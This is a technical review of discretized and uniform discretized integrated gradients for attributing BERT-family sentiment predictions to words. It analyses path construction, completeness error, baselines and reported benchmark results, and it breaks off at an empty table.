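| Candidate | Monotonic dimensions | After Monotonize | Distance moved |
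|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5, −0.1) | 2 | (0.6, 0.18, −0.1) | 0.32 |
| (1.0, 0.25, −0.3) | 1 | (0.81, 0.18, −0.3) | 0.20 |
| (0.7, −0.4, 0.3) | 1 | (0.7, 0.18, −0.45) | 0.95 |

MaxCount selects the first candidate because two of its coordinates are in range. Greedy selects the second, which has two coordinates out of range, but only by 0.1 and 0.05. MaxCount does not measure how far a coordinate is out of range, so it selects a word that is far out of range in one dimension over a word that is slightly out of range in two.

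The choice also affects how fast the path moves. MaxCount's new point is 0.50 away from the current word, while Greedy's is 0.22 away. Neither rule selects directly for progress towards the baseline. Greedy accepts a candidate just outside the permitted range if the correction is small. MaxCount gives the same weight to a coordinate that has barely left the current word as to one that has almost reached the baseline.

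MaxCount had a lower word-approximation error (the average distance to the nearest real word) than Greedy in all nine combinations of model and dataset, even though Greedy minimises the distance from each point to its anchor. For BERT on SST2, the error was 0.173 with MaxCount and 0.249 with Greedy. Greedy probably does worse because it optimises one step at a time. The anchor it picks at each step determines which neighbours are available for the next one, and those may fit badly. Sanyal and Ren leave the influence of the embedding distribution to future work.

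### How one step leads to the next

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how DIG repeats these steps. In the main text, the anchor $a$ becomes the new $w$ for the next round. The pseudocode in the appendix loops over the $m$ steps without changing the current word, so every round searches the same neighbourhood, selects the same anchor and stores the same point.

The main text also causes a problem if the anchor replaces the current word in every respect. Suppose the first step is the one above, with anchor $(0.6, 0.5, -0.1)$ and new point $(0.6, 0.18, -0.1)$, and the second anchor is $(0.3, 0.4, 0.2)$. If Monotonize measures the permitted range from the first anchor, the second coordinate may be anything from 0 to 0.5, so it keeps the value 0.4. But the first step moved this coordinate from 0.2 down to 0.18. It would now rise to 0.4, above its starting value, which breaks the monotonicity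 that Monotonize is supposed to guarantee.

To avoid this, the algorithm has to carry both the anchor and the adjusted point to the next step. It uses the anchor to look up neighbours, because the graph contains only real words, and the adjusted point to determine the permitted range. The second coordinate must then lie between 0 and 0.18, so Monotonize replaces 0.4 with a value a tenth of the way from 0.18 to 0.

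| Version | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode as printed | (0.6, 0.18, −0.1) | (0.6, 0.18, −0.1) |
| Anchor replaces the current word entirely | (0.6, 0.18, −0.1) | (0.3, 0.4, −0.09) |
| Anchor for the search, adjusted point for the range | (0.6, 0.18, −0.1) | (0.3, 0.162, −0.09) |

Only the last version produces a monotonic path that keeps moving. It also agrees with a statement elsewhere in the main text that later steps use both the previous anchor and the previous adjusted point.

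The printed pseudocode most likely omits an update to the word that the code used in the experiments included. Without that update, all the intermediate points would be identical, and the sum would have only two non-zero steps, one from the baseline to the repeated point and one from there to the word. Such a coarse sum would hardly reach the average Delta of 2.3% that Sanyal and Ren report for 10 points, when IG with 10 steps has 8.1%. In the description they published with their code, they also mention a zigzag path that comes from repeating the step, and a loop that never updates the word can't produce one.

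DIG finds the points in the reverse of their order in the sum. The search starts at the word, so the first point it finds is the last one in the sum before the sentence. When the search ends, the path continues from the last point found to the baseline, however far away that is.

This last jump can be long. A coordinate whose anchors are always out of range moves $1/m$ of its remaining distance to the baseline at each step. A path of 30 points has 28 between the word and the baseline, so when the search ends, $(29/30)^{28}$, or about 39%, of the coordinate's original distance remains. The path covers this distance in one step, and the sum multiplies all of it by the gradient at the baseline. This is the worst case, since a single anchor in range can move a coordinate most of the way.

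### Why more points don't refine the path

In IG, a higher $m$ only samples the same line more finely, which shrinks Delta, the completeness gap. But changing $m$ in DIG changes the path, because the search depends on $m$. Sanyal and Ren measured the effect of changing $m$ for MaxCount with DistilBERT on SST2.

| Points ($m$) | Delta of IG | Delta of DIG |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 3.4% | 4.9% |
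| 100 | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| 300 | 0.7% | 11.0% |

Raising $m$ when Delta is too large, the usual advice for IG, therefore makes DIG worse. With the 5% threshold, DIG passes the check at 10 points, just passes at 30 and fails at 100.

The worked example shows why the steps don't shrink. Raising $m$ from 10 to 300 changes the first new point from $(0.6, 0.18, -0.1)$ to about $(0.6, 0.199, -0.1)$. Only the out-of-range coordinate takes a smaller step. The first coordinate still jumps from 0.9 to 0.6 because the anchor is a real word, whose location doesn't depend on $m$. On IG's straight line, the same coordinate would move 0.09 per step with 10 steps and 0.003 with 300.

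This explains why Delta doesn't fall, but not why it rises. Sanyal and Ren attribute the rise to the greater difficulty of approximating the integral on a longer path. A higher $m$ does make the chain of anchors longer. The path's length can't grow without limit, because no coordinate doubles back on a monotonic path, but it can exceed the straight-line distance, as a staircase across a square is longer than the diagonal. In two dimensions the path can be at most 1.41 times as long as the straight line, but in 768 dimensions it can be up to $\sqrt{768}$, or about 28, times as long. Sanyal and Ren don't measure the length of their paths, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

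### Adding midpoints

To reduce Delta without changing the path, Sanyal and Ren keep the points they have and insert the midpoint between each pair of neighbours. They call this up-sampling. If the path for a word is $w, w_1, w_2, \dots, w'$, one round gives

$$w,\ \frac{w + w_1}{2},\ w_1,\ \frac{w_1 + w_2}{2},\ w_2,\ \dots,\ w' .$$

Each further round adds a midpoint between every two neighboring points from the previous round. This is the same as joining DIG's points with straight lines and sampling those lines increasingly finely. The sum then approaches the exact integral along this bent path, and Delta approaches zero.

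The saturating function from the beginning, which rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and then stays flat, shows how adding midpoints reduces the error. Suppose a path from 0 to 2 has points at 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1.5 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the other two, so the DIG sum is $0.3 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.5$, although the output rises by only 1. The error comes from the step between 0.9 and 1.5, where the sum uses the slope at 0.9 throughout even though the function is flat after $x = 1$. One round of midpoints adds a point at 1.2, which shortens this step and brings the sum to 1.2. A second round adds a point at 1.05 and brings the sum to 1.05.

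Sanyal and Ren up-sampled a 30-point path for up to three rounds, again with MaxCount, DistilBERT and SST2. Each round turns $p$ points into $2p - 1$.

| Rounds of midpoints | Points on the path | Delta | Word-approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 4.9% | 0.227 |
| 1 | 59 | 3.7% | 0.230 |
| 2 | 117 | 2.8% | 0.232 |
| 3 | 233 | 1.9% | 0.233 |

Up-sampling reduces the error slowly. Doubling the number of points in a sum of this kind should roughly halve the error once the gradient changes smoothly from one point to the next, but here each doubling removed only a quarter to a third of it. With 233 points, DIG still has a larger Delta than IG has with 100. The gradient probably changes abruptly within some of the longer steps, and the sum captures this only after several rounds of adding midpoints.

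The table suggests that the straight stretches between DIG's points are, on average, about as close to real words as the points themselves, even though a point halfway between two positions near words need not be near any word. The average error rose from 0.227 to 0.230 after one round, so the new midpoints must have an average error of about 0.233. Log-odds got slightly worse with each round, from −1.259 to −1.181, but Sanyal and Ren doubt that the smaller Delta caused this.

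### The size of the neighbourhood and the cost of the search

The number of neighbours $K$ also affects Delta. Sanyal and Ren tried six values with 30 points and no up-sampling.

| Neighbours ($K$) | Delta | Word-approximation error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.4% | 0.276 |
| 30 | 12.2% | 0.310 |
| 100 | 14.2% | 0.276 |
| 200 | 10.6% | 0.295 |
| 300 | 8.5% | 0.286 |
| 500 | 4.9% | 0.227 |

Only the largest neighbourhood meets the 5% threshold. A likely reason for the trend is that MaxCount can more often find an anchor with many coordinates in range when the neighbourhood is larger. More coordinates then follow the anchors towards the baseline, and fewer depend on the slow $1/m$ correction and the long jump at the end. The word-approximation error, by contrast, fluctuates between 10 and 300 neighbours and drops only at 500, so considering more candidates doesn't reliably bring the path closer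 to real words.

Each of the $n$ words in a sentence needs about $m$ steps, and each step examines $K$ neighbours, so the search takes time proportional to $nmK$, written $O(nmK)$. For a sentence of 25 words with 30 points and 500 neighbours, that is about 375,000 candidates. Comparing each candidate in all 768 dimensions takes nearly 290 million comparisons of single numbers. IG needs no search. Both methods compute about the same number of gradients if they use the same number of points, and up-sampling adds gradients but no searching.

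A computer can process the words of a sentence in parallel, because each word has its own path, and can do the same for all the neighbours of one anchor. But it has to take the steps along a path in order, because the anchor selected at each step determines the neighbourhood for the next. Sanyal and Ren identify this as the bottleneck and hope for a search method that finds the points without iterating. Once all the points are known, a program can pass them to the model in one batch to compute the gradients, as the code in tint does.

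A simpler way to save time would be to store each word's path after the first search and reuse it. A word's path is the same in every sentence because the search uses only the embedding table, the baseline and the settings $m$ and $K$. It doesn't use the rest of the sentence or the model's layers above the embeddings.

The same property limits how well the path can fit the text. The word "fine" has the same embedding at the model's input whether the sentence is about a fine film or a fine for speeding, so DIG looks up the same neighbours and uses the same anchors for both, even if those anchors make sense in only one.

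### All the words still move at once

DIG searches for each word's path separately, then combines the $k$-th point of every path into the $k$-th input to the model. All the words therefore move away from their original positions together, as they do in IG. When DIG measures the gradient for "bad" in "not bad", it has usually moved "not" towards some other word too.

Combining the paths also changes the relative timing of the words. On IG's straight line, every word has covered the same fraction of its distance at each point. With DIG, one word may have an anchor close to the baseline while another has barely moved. The product $x_1x_2$ in the previous section showed that a difference in timing alone can change the scores. If DIG's scores are more faithful than IG's, the improvement could come from the timing or from the shorter distance to real words, and comparing only these two methods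 can't separate the two causes.

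## What the tests of discretized integrated gradients found

In 2021, Sanyal and Ren found that DIG beat IG on log-odds in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset they tried. They attribute the gain to DIG's points lying closer to real words, but their data support that explanation much less strongly than they support the gain.

### The experiments

Sanyal and Ren presented the results in November 2021 at EMNLP, a language processing conference. They downloaded copies of the three models already trained on each of the three datasets, and used [PAD] as the baseline and the usual 20% cut-off. They tested on the full SST2 test set. For each of the other two datasets, they report using a random sample of 2,000 test reviews to save computing time. However, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) reports only 1,066 examples in the Rotten Tomatoes test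 set, so the experiment probably used all of them.

The comparison also included gradient-times-input, DeepLIFT and GradShap, which Enguehard describes as an approximation of IG. The results for DistilBERT on SST2 are typical of the cases where DIG did well.

| Method | Log-odds (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Word-approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
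| Gradient-times-input | −0.402 | 0.112 | 0.375 | – |
| DeepLIFT | −0.196 | 0.053 | 0.489 | – |
| GradShap | −0.778 | 0.216 | 0.308 | – |
| IG | −0.950 | 0.248 | 0.275 | 0.344 |
| DIG, Greedy | −1.222 | 0.310 | 0.237 | 0.229 |
| DIG, MaxCount | −1.259 | 0.307 | 0.241 | 0.227 |

Log-odds is an average of logarithms, so its exponential gives a typical ratio of probabilities. Replacing the words that IG ranks highest leaves the predicted class with about 39% of its original probability ($e^{-0.950}$), while replacing those that MaxCount ranks highest leaves about 28% ($e^{-1.259}$).

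The size of this advantage depends on how many words the test replaces. IG and DIG had the same log-odds when Sanyal and Ren replaced only the top 5% of words. The gap widened as they replaced more, then levelled off. In an SST2 sentence of average length, 5% is about one word. Both methods therefore seem equally good at finding the most important word, and DIG's advantage comes from the words it ranks after that.

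### Eight wins out of nine

Sanyal and Ren write that DIG outperforms the other methods in eight of the nine settings and that this holds for all the metrics. The table below lists log-odds for IG and both versions of DIG. Its last column gives the metrics on which the better version of DIG beat all four other methods.

| Model and dataset | IG | Greedy | MaxCount | Where DIG came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
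| DistilBERT, SST2 | −0.950 | −1.222 | −1.259 | All three |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | −0.446 | −0.878 | −0.795 | All three |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.424 | −0.501 | −0.467 | All three |
| RoBERTa, SST2 | −0.738 | −0.756 | −0.826 | All three |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | −0.733 | −0.683 | −0.470 | None |
| RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.368 | −0.393 | −0.361 | Log-odds, sufficiency |
| BERT, SST2 | −0.670 | −0.879 | −0.777 | Log-odds, comprehensiveness |
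| BERT, IMDB | −0.641 | −1.152 | −0.995 | Log-odds, comprehensiveness |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.789 | −1.056 | −0.874 | Log-odds, comprehensiveness |

The claim is correct for log-odds. DIG came first on comprehensiveness in seven settings but on sufficiency in only five. It came first on all three metrics in four settings.

Most of DIG's failures are on BERT, where simpler methods had better sufficiency (lower is better). GradShap scored 0.333 on SST2 and 0.388 on Rotten Tomatoes, while the better version of DIG scored 0.374 and 0.416. On IMDB, even gradient-times-input beat DIG, with 0.231 against 0.240. For RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, IG had only slightly higher comprehensiveness than DIG, with 0.149 against 0.148.

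DIG does better when compared with IG alone, beating it on all three metrics in seven settings. But this count uses whichever of DIG's two search rules worked better in each setting. If a user has to choose one rule in advance, DIG beats IG on all three metrics in six settings with Greedy and in five with MaxCount. Greedy does so in every setting with DistilBERT and BERT but in none with RoBERTa.

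For RoBERTa on IMDB, IG scored best on every metric. Its comprehensiveness was 0.226, against 0.198 for Greedy and 0.121 for MaxCount, and its sufficiency was 0.084, against 0.100 and 0.213. Sanyal and Ren give no margins of error for their main results, so it is hard to tell which of the small differences, whether they favor IG or DIG, would hold for a different sample of reviews.

### Later runs of the same comparison

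Enguehard repeated the comparison in 2023 for all nine settings, using Greedy and, in one set of runs, the same [PAD] baseline. In those runs, DIG again beat IG on log-odds in eight settings. The exception this time was RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, where IG was slightly ahead, with −0.360 against −0.346. For RoBERTa on IMDB, where IG had won before, DIG won on all three metrics, with log-odds of −0.626 against −0.499.

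IG's log-odds there moved from −0.733 in the 2021 experiment to −0.499 in Enguehard's. This shift of 0.234 is larger than IG's lead over Greedy in 2021, which was 0.050. A different sample of reviews could account for part of the shift. RoBERTa's scores also changed on SST2, while DistilBERT's scores for DIG stayed the same, so Enguehard may have used a different trained copy of RoBERTa.

For DistilBERT and BERT on SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes, his DIG scores match the 2021 Greedy scores to the last printed digit. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test the method again, so his run isn't fully independent evidence.

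Sinha Roy and Kundu found a smaller advantage for DIG over IG when they compared them on DistilBERT and BERT. DIG still did better on all three metrics for both models on SST2. But for DistilBERT on IMDB, the setting with the second-largest gain in 2021, log-odds was −0.566 for DIG and −0.569 for IG. For BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, IG did better on all three metrics. The IMDB sample contained only about 650 reviews, however, and DIG's median Delta was above 30% in every sentiment setting, far over the 5% that Sanyal and Ren allowed, so this version of DIG may not be fairly comparable to theirs.

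DIG has an advantage with [PAD] on some models and datasets, but the size of that advantage varies considerably between experiments. Enguehard found that it disappears when [MASK] replaces [PAD].

### Random anchors do almost as well

To find which part of DIG produces the gain, Sanyal and Ren replaced its search for anchors with random choices. One variant picks each anchor at random from the entire vocabulary, and the other from the current word's neighbours. Both then adjust the anchor with Monotonize as usual. The table gives log-odds for DistilBERT, with the random variants averaged over five runs.

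| Choice of anchor | SST2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (IG) | −0.950 | −0.446 | −0.424 |
| Random word from the vocabulary | −1.217 | −0.834 | −0.474 |
| Random neighbour | −1.247 | −0.854 | −0.460 |
| MaxCount | −1.259 | −0.795 | −0.467 |
| Greedy | −1.222 | −0.878 | −0.501 |

On IMDB, the best version of DIG improves on IG by 0.432. Choosing words at random from the vocabulary improves on IG by 0.388, which is 90% of that gain. The share is 86% on SST2 and 65% on Rotten Tomatoes, where the best version's gain is only 0.077.

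The search for an anchor accounts for most of the computation DIG adds to IG, but it contributes little to log-odds. Averaged over the three datasets, random neighbours score −0.854, which is better than MaxCount's −0.840 and close to Greedy's −0.867. MaxCount scores worse than both random variants on IMDB, and worse than random words from the whole vocabulary on Rotten Tomatoes. Greedy scores worse than random neighbours on SST2. Sanyal and Ren conclude that their search rules help, because the best version of DIG beats both random variants on each dataset, but that comparison again picks the better rule for each dataset after seeing the results.

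Neighbours made better anchors than words from the whole vocabulary on SST2 and IMDB, which fits the idea that closeness in meaning helps, but they did slightly worse on Rotten Tomatoes.

Sanyal and Ren conclude more broadly from the random variants that points near real words improve the explanation, but a random anchor doesn't guarantee a point near a word. If the current word, the baseline and the anchor are three random draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the middle value in any one coordinate, so the anchor's value falls between the other two a third of the time. Monotonize would then keep about 256 of the anchor's 768 coordinates and overwrite the rest. The result could be far from the anchor and from every other word. Sanyal and Ren do not report the word-approximation error (WAE) of the random variants, so the experiment can't show that closeness to words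 is what these variants have in common with DIG.

The random variants share DIG's uneven steps and its differences in timing between words, and timing alone can change the scores. A more informative control would keep the uneven steps and the timing but place the points away from real words. If such a path also beat IG, closeness to words could not be the main reason for the gain.

### Paths closer to words don't score better

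Comparing the versions of DIG with each other also tests whether closeness to real words drives the gain, since they differ in WAE but share most of their other features. If it does, MaxCount should do better than Greedy, because MaxCount has the lower WAE in all nine settings. But MaxCount has the better log-odds in only two, both on SST2. For BERT on SST2, Greedy has the better log-odds, at −0.879 against −0.777, even though MaxCount stays much closer to real words.

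The experiment on neighbourhood size supports the same conclusion. With 30 neighbours, MaxCount's WAE was 0.310, close to IG's 0.344, yet its log-odds of −1.263 matched the −1.259 it reached with 500. Using 30 neighbours therefore gave the full gain in log-odds over IG with less than a third of the reduction in WAE seen with 500. The best log-odds, −1.277, came with 100 neighbours and a WAE of 0.276.

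The gain also varies between models with the same reduction in WAE. On SST2, MaxCount lowers WAE by 34% for both DistilBERT and RoBERTa, but log-odds improve by 0.309 for DistilBERT and 0.088 for RoBERTa.

The measurements give no reason to expect that lowering WAE further would improve the scores. Being near real words could still help, since WAE ignores which directions in the embedding space matter to the model. It might also be enough to move a short way off IG's line, with no further benefit from getting closer to real words.

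### Correlations from three points

Sanyal and Ren also calculated the correlation between WAE and log-odds in each setting. A positive correlation means that paths closer to words tend to have better log-odds. They report an average of 0.32 over the nine settings, or 0.45 without RoBERTa on IMDB. They call the relationship weak and say it is hard to tell whether it is causal.

Each correlation rests on only three points, one each for IG, Greedy and MaxCount. Calculating them again from the published scores gives these values.

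| Dataset | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| IMDB | 0.98 | −0.69 | 0.51 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Eight of them agree with the printed values to within 0.01. The exception is RoBERTa on SST2, for which Sanyal and Ren print 0.00. The three values of WAE are 0.669, 0.460 and 0.439, with log-odds of −0.738, −0.756 and −0.826. Multiplying each pair's deviations from the two averages and adding the products gives 0.0085. The usual scaling factor, the square root of the two sums of squared deviations multiplied together, is 0.0118. The correlation is therefore

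$$r = \frac{0.0085}{0.0118} \approx 0.72 .$$

With this correction, the average rises from 0.32 to 0.40, and from 0.45 to 0.54 without RoBERTa on IMDB.

The correction strengthens Sanyal and Ren's case on paper, but three points can support very little. If two quantities are unrelated and normally distributed, the chance that three independent pairs have a correlation of at least $r$ in either direction is

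$$P = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r .$$

Three points of unrelated data would produce a correlation at least as strong as $r = 0.72$ about 49% of the time. With three points, a correlation must reach 0.997 to meet the conventional 5% threshold. Even the value for DistilBERT on SST2, which is 0.996 before rounding, falls just short.

The three points aren't independent either, because two of them come from versions of the same method. For DistilBERT on SST2, Greedy and MaxCount have almost the same WAE and similar log-odds, so they are nearly a single point. Any two points lie exactly on a line, so a correlation near 1 mostly reflects the fact that DIG beat IG in this setting. Averaging nine such correlations repeats the comparison between IG and DIG, and can't separate the effect of closeness to words from the effects of other differences between the methods.

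### What readers preferred

Sanyal and Ren also asked annotators to compare explanations from DIG, IG and GradShap. They selected 50 sentences of 5 to 25 words from each of two datasets, SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes, and explained DistilBERT's predictions on the first and BERT's on the second. Each explanation highlighted the sentence's words, with stronger colours for larger scores. The annotators saw the highlighted sentences with the model's prediction and ranked the three explanations from 1 to 3, where 1 was the most comprehensive and best justified the prediction.

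Annotators ranked DIG's highlights better than IG's on average for both datasets. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if annotators had no real preference) was below 0.001 for SST2 and below 0.0001 for Rotten Tomatoes. Sanyal and Ren don't say how many annotators took part. They also tested only cases favourable to DIG. For each dataset they used the version of DIG that had performed best, and in both settings DIG had clearly beaten IG on log-odds.

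Sanyal and Ren conclude that people find DIG's explanations trustworthy. This conclusion concerns plausibility and doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful. Suppose a classifier has learned that reviews mentioning Spielberg are usually positive, and it labels "spielberg has made a wonderful film" positive mainly because of the name. A faithful explanation would highlight "spielberg". Most readers would probably prefer one that highlights "wonderful", because they would have relied on that word themselves.

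Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of explanations, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Better performance by users doesn't show that explanations are faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how it reached its decisions.

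Plausible explanations can do harm if they are unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing but false explanation of it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly warns that it is confirmation bias to accept IG's image explanations because they look sensible, which they do because they highlight the objects that people would look at.

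The automated scores avoid human judgement, but according to Jacovi and Goldberg, tests that erase words assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which is not true of phrases such as "not bad". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem in 2026, because different tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. The agreement between readers' judgements and log-odds is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't remove the weaknesses of either.

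Sanyal and Ren also show DIG's and IG's highlights side by side for ten SST2 sentences, and consider DIG's more plausible for seven. One of the seven is "first good, then bothersome", which DistilBERT labels positive but most people would probably call negative. A reader can therefore judge whether the highlights fit the label, but can't tell from them why the model chose it.

Sanyal and Ren find IG's highlights more plausible for the remaining three sentences. Two are positive: "the spark of special anime magic here is unmistakable and hard to resist", and a longer one that ends by calling a film "still pretty darned good". The third, "the issue of faith is not explored very deeply", is negative. They include these cases to show that DIG doesn't always look better, and they recommend relying more on automated metrics and human evaluations than on individual examples. Their human evaluation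 has a larger sample than the ten examples, but it also measures only how convincing the highlights look.

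## Uniform discretized integrated gradients

In December 2024, Sinha Roy and Kundu proposed uniform discretized integrated gradients (UDIG), whose path still passes near real words but which searches for those words along IG's straight line. UDIG scored better than IG and DIG in almost all of their tests. But they also changed the baseline from [PAD] to [MASK], and that change alone may explain most of the improvement.

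### Anchors near the straight line

DIG looks for each anchor among the neighbours of the previous one. Nothing in this search pulls the anchors steadily towards the baseline, so they can bunch together near the word or drift off to one side and leave a long jump at the end. Sinha Roy and Kundu want the points to be evenly spread and to stay close to the line. For each word, UDIG therefore builds the path in three steps:

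1. It marks equidistant points on the straight line between the baseline and the word, as IG does.
2. It finds the $k$ nearest vocabulary words to each point and picks one of them as the anchor, using DIG's Greedy or MaxCount rule.
3. It shifts the anchor's out-of-range coordinates with Monotonize, as DIG does.

UDIG then computes the scores with the same sum as DIG. Because every search starts from its own point on the line, a badly placed anchor doesn't affect the next one. The words of a sentence also move along their lines at roughly the same rate, since UDIG searches for their anchors around the same fraction of each line. UDIG still searches for each word separately, so the combined sentence can be as strange as in DIG.

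Evenly spaced search points don't guarantee evenly spaced anchors. Suppose the vocabulary contains only [MASK] at $(0,0)$, "fine" at $(2,1)$ and "good" at $(4,0)$, and UDIG marks the points $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(3,0)$ on the line from [MASK] to "good". The search has to exclude [MASK] and "good", just as DIG's search excludes the current word, so "fine" is the anchor for all three points. Monotonize changes the anchor's second coordinate from 1 to 0, and all three points end up at $(2,0)$. A real vocabulary offers more candidates, but neighbouring points on the line can still share an anchor.

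The path may also turn back. DIG requires each coordinate to stay within its range and never reverse, while the condition Sinha Roy and Kundu print requires only that it stay within its range. If a coordinate runs from 0 to 1, the anchor for the halfway point could have the value 0.7 and the next anchor 0.4. Such a path still satisfies completeness, but it no longer guarantees non-decreasing positivity. Sinha Roy and Kundu say they ensure monotonicity along the whole path, so their code may enforce the order even though their formula doesn't.

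### Why the baseline changed

Sinha Roy and Kundu chose [MASK] because the model's output for a baseline should be close to zero. They compared the outputs for sequences made up of each token.

| Baseline token | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [MASK] | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| [PAD] | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

Some of these values exceed 1, so they can't be probabilities. They are probably the raw class scores that the model later converts into probabilities. A raw score near zero doesn't by itself make a baseline neutral, because the probabilities in a two-class model depend on the difference between the two scores.

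Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that [PAD] does worse because training may have changed its embedding, whereas Enguehard prefers [MASK] because he regards [PAD] as untrained.

### What the search costs

DIG can compute its graph of neighbours once because its anchors are always vocabulary words. UDIG searches from points between words, and those points aren't in the graph. For a 25-word sentence with 30 points per word, comparing every point with all 30,000 vocabulary entries takes 22.5 million comparisons. With 500 neighbours per anchor, DIG examines 375,000 candidates for the same sentence.

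With 30 points per path, Sinha Roy and Kundu found that DIG took twice as long as IG and UDIG six times as long. They also compared the methods on Rotten Tomatoes with equal computing time, which allowed 60 points for IG, 30 for DIG and 10 for UDIG. UDIG had the best log-odds, at −1.128, against −0.936 for IG and −0.912 for DIG. It also had the highest comprehensiveness, at 0.285, while sufficiency was almost the same for all three. UDIG's log-odds was slightly better with 10 points than with 30 (−1.073), so users may be able to avoid most of the extra computing time.

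### The reported results

The sentiment tests used DistilBERT and BERT but not RoBERTa, on which DIG had done worst in 2021. Each table cell gives the scores of IG, DIG and UDIG in that order.

| Model and dataset | Log-odds (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST2 | −0.950 / −1.229 / −1.653 | 0.248 / 0.301 / 0.389 | 0.275 / 0.238 / 0.165 |
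| BERT, SST2 | −0.670 / −0.835 / −1.024 | 0.237 / 0.293 / 0.293 | 0.396 / 0.371 / 0.342 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | −0.569 / −0.566 / −0.966 | 0.209 / 0.218 / 0.365 | 0.166 / 0.174 / 0.133 |
| BERT, IMDB | −0.598 / −0.739 / −1.082 | 0.145 / 0.141 / 0.191 | 0.357 / 0.321 / 0.314 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.424 / −0.482 / −0.531 | 0.208 / 0.245 / 0.273 | 0.190 / 0.193 / 0.191 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.935 / −0.912 / −1.073 | 0.250 / 0.233 / 0.280 | 0.401 / 0.416 / 0.409 |

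UDIG came first in 15 of the 18 comparisons and tied with DIG in one. IG had slightly better sufficiency for both models on Rotten Tomatoes.

Sinha Roy and Kundu also tested question answering, using BERT and 950 examples from SQuAD, a dataset in which the model must find a question's answer in a passage. BERT predicts where the answer starts and where it ends, so each method explains two outputs. They masked the top 50% of tokens instead of the usual 20%, but never the token that separates the question from the passage.

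| Output and metric | IG | DIG | UDIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, comprehensiveness | 0.732 | 0.724 | 0.742 |
| End, comprehensiveness | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.751 |
| Start, sufficiency | 0.472 | 0.523 | 0.446 |
| End, sufficiency | 0.491 | 0.531 | 0.468 |

UDIG did best on all four measures and DIG did worst. The differences in comprehensiveness are small, perhaps because masking half of the tokens damages the prediction whichever method selects them. Without a comparison with random scores, it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to each method's choice of tokens.

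### Two very different values of Delta

UDIG also had a lower Delta than DIG in every test. The table gives the median for each setting.

| Setting | DIG | UDIG |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST2 | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| BERT, SST2 | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 30.5% | 20.1% |
| BERT, IMDB | 110.4% | 15.5% |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 34.6% | 31.5% |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 71.8% | 26.0% |
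| BERT, SQuAD, start | 36.9% | 18.8% |
| BERT, SQuAD, end | 38.4% | 20.0% |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 2021 results. For DIG with DistilBERT on SST2, Sanyal and Ren reported an average Delta of 4.9%, while Sinha Roy and Kundu found a median of 33%. The difference between an average and a median can't explain this gap. If the median is 33%, at least half of the sentences have an error of 33% or more, so the average size of the errors must be at least 16.5%.

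Both papers seem to have used the same version of DIG. Sinha Roy and Kundu added one round of midpoints to the path in all their experiments. When Sanyal and Ren did this with MaxCount, they got an average Delta of 3.7% and a log-odds of −1.229, which exactly matches the later DIG result.

If the paths were the same, the papers must have calculated Delta differently. One may have averaged signed errors, which partly cancel, while the other averaged absolute errors. Errors of +30% and −28%, for example, average 1% with their signs and 29% without. The papers may also have divided the error by different totals, and neither gives a formula for the percentage. A smaller neighbourhood could also explain the difference, since Sanyal and Ren measured a Delta of 21.4% with only 10 neighbours, but the identical log-odds would then be a coincidence.

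UDIG's advantage over DIG in Delta may also come partly from the baseline. Suppose the model's output for a 25-token sentence is 4. With the baseline outputs above, the scores should add up to 3.20 for [PAD] and 3.95 for [MASK], so an error of 0.8 in their sum is 25% of the correct total for [PAD] but 20% for [MASK].

In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that the baseline affects Delta. They applied IG to a RoBERTa-based model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. Using the same straight-line method throughout, they found the smallest completeness error with [MASK], while [PAD] was among the worst of the four baselines they tried.

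### Plain IG with the same baseline

Sinha Roy and Kundu's IG scores for SST2 are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with [PAD], for both DistilBERT and BERT. The comparison is therefore between UDIG with [MASK] and IG with [PAD]. Sinha Roy and Kundu write that [MASK] improved their metrics, but they report no scores for UDIG with [PAD] or IG with [MASK].

Enguehard had already tested IG and DIG with [MASK] in 2023. The next table adds his results on SST2.

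| Model | Method and baseline | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
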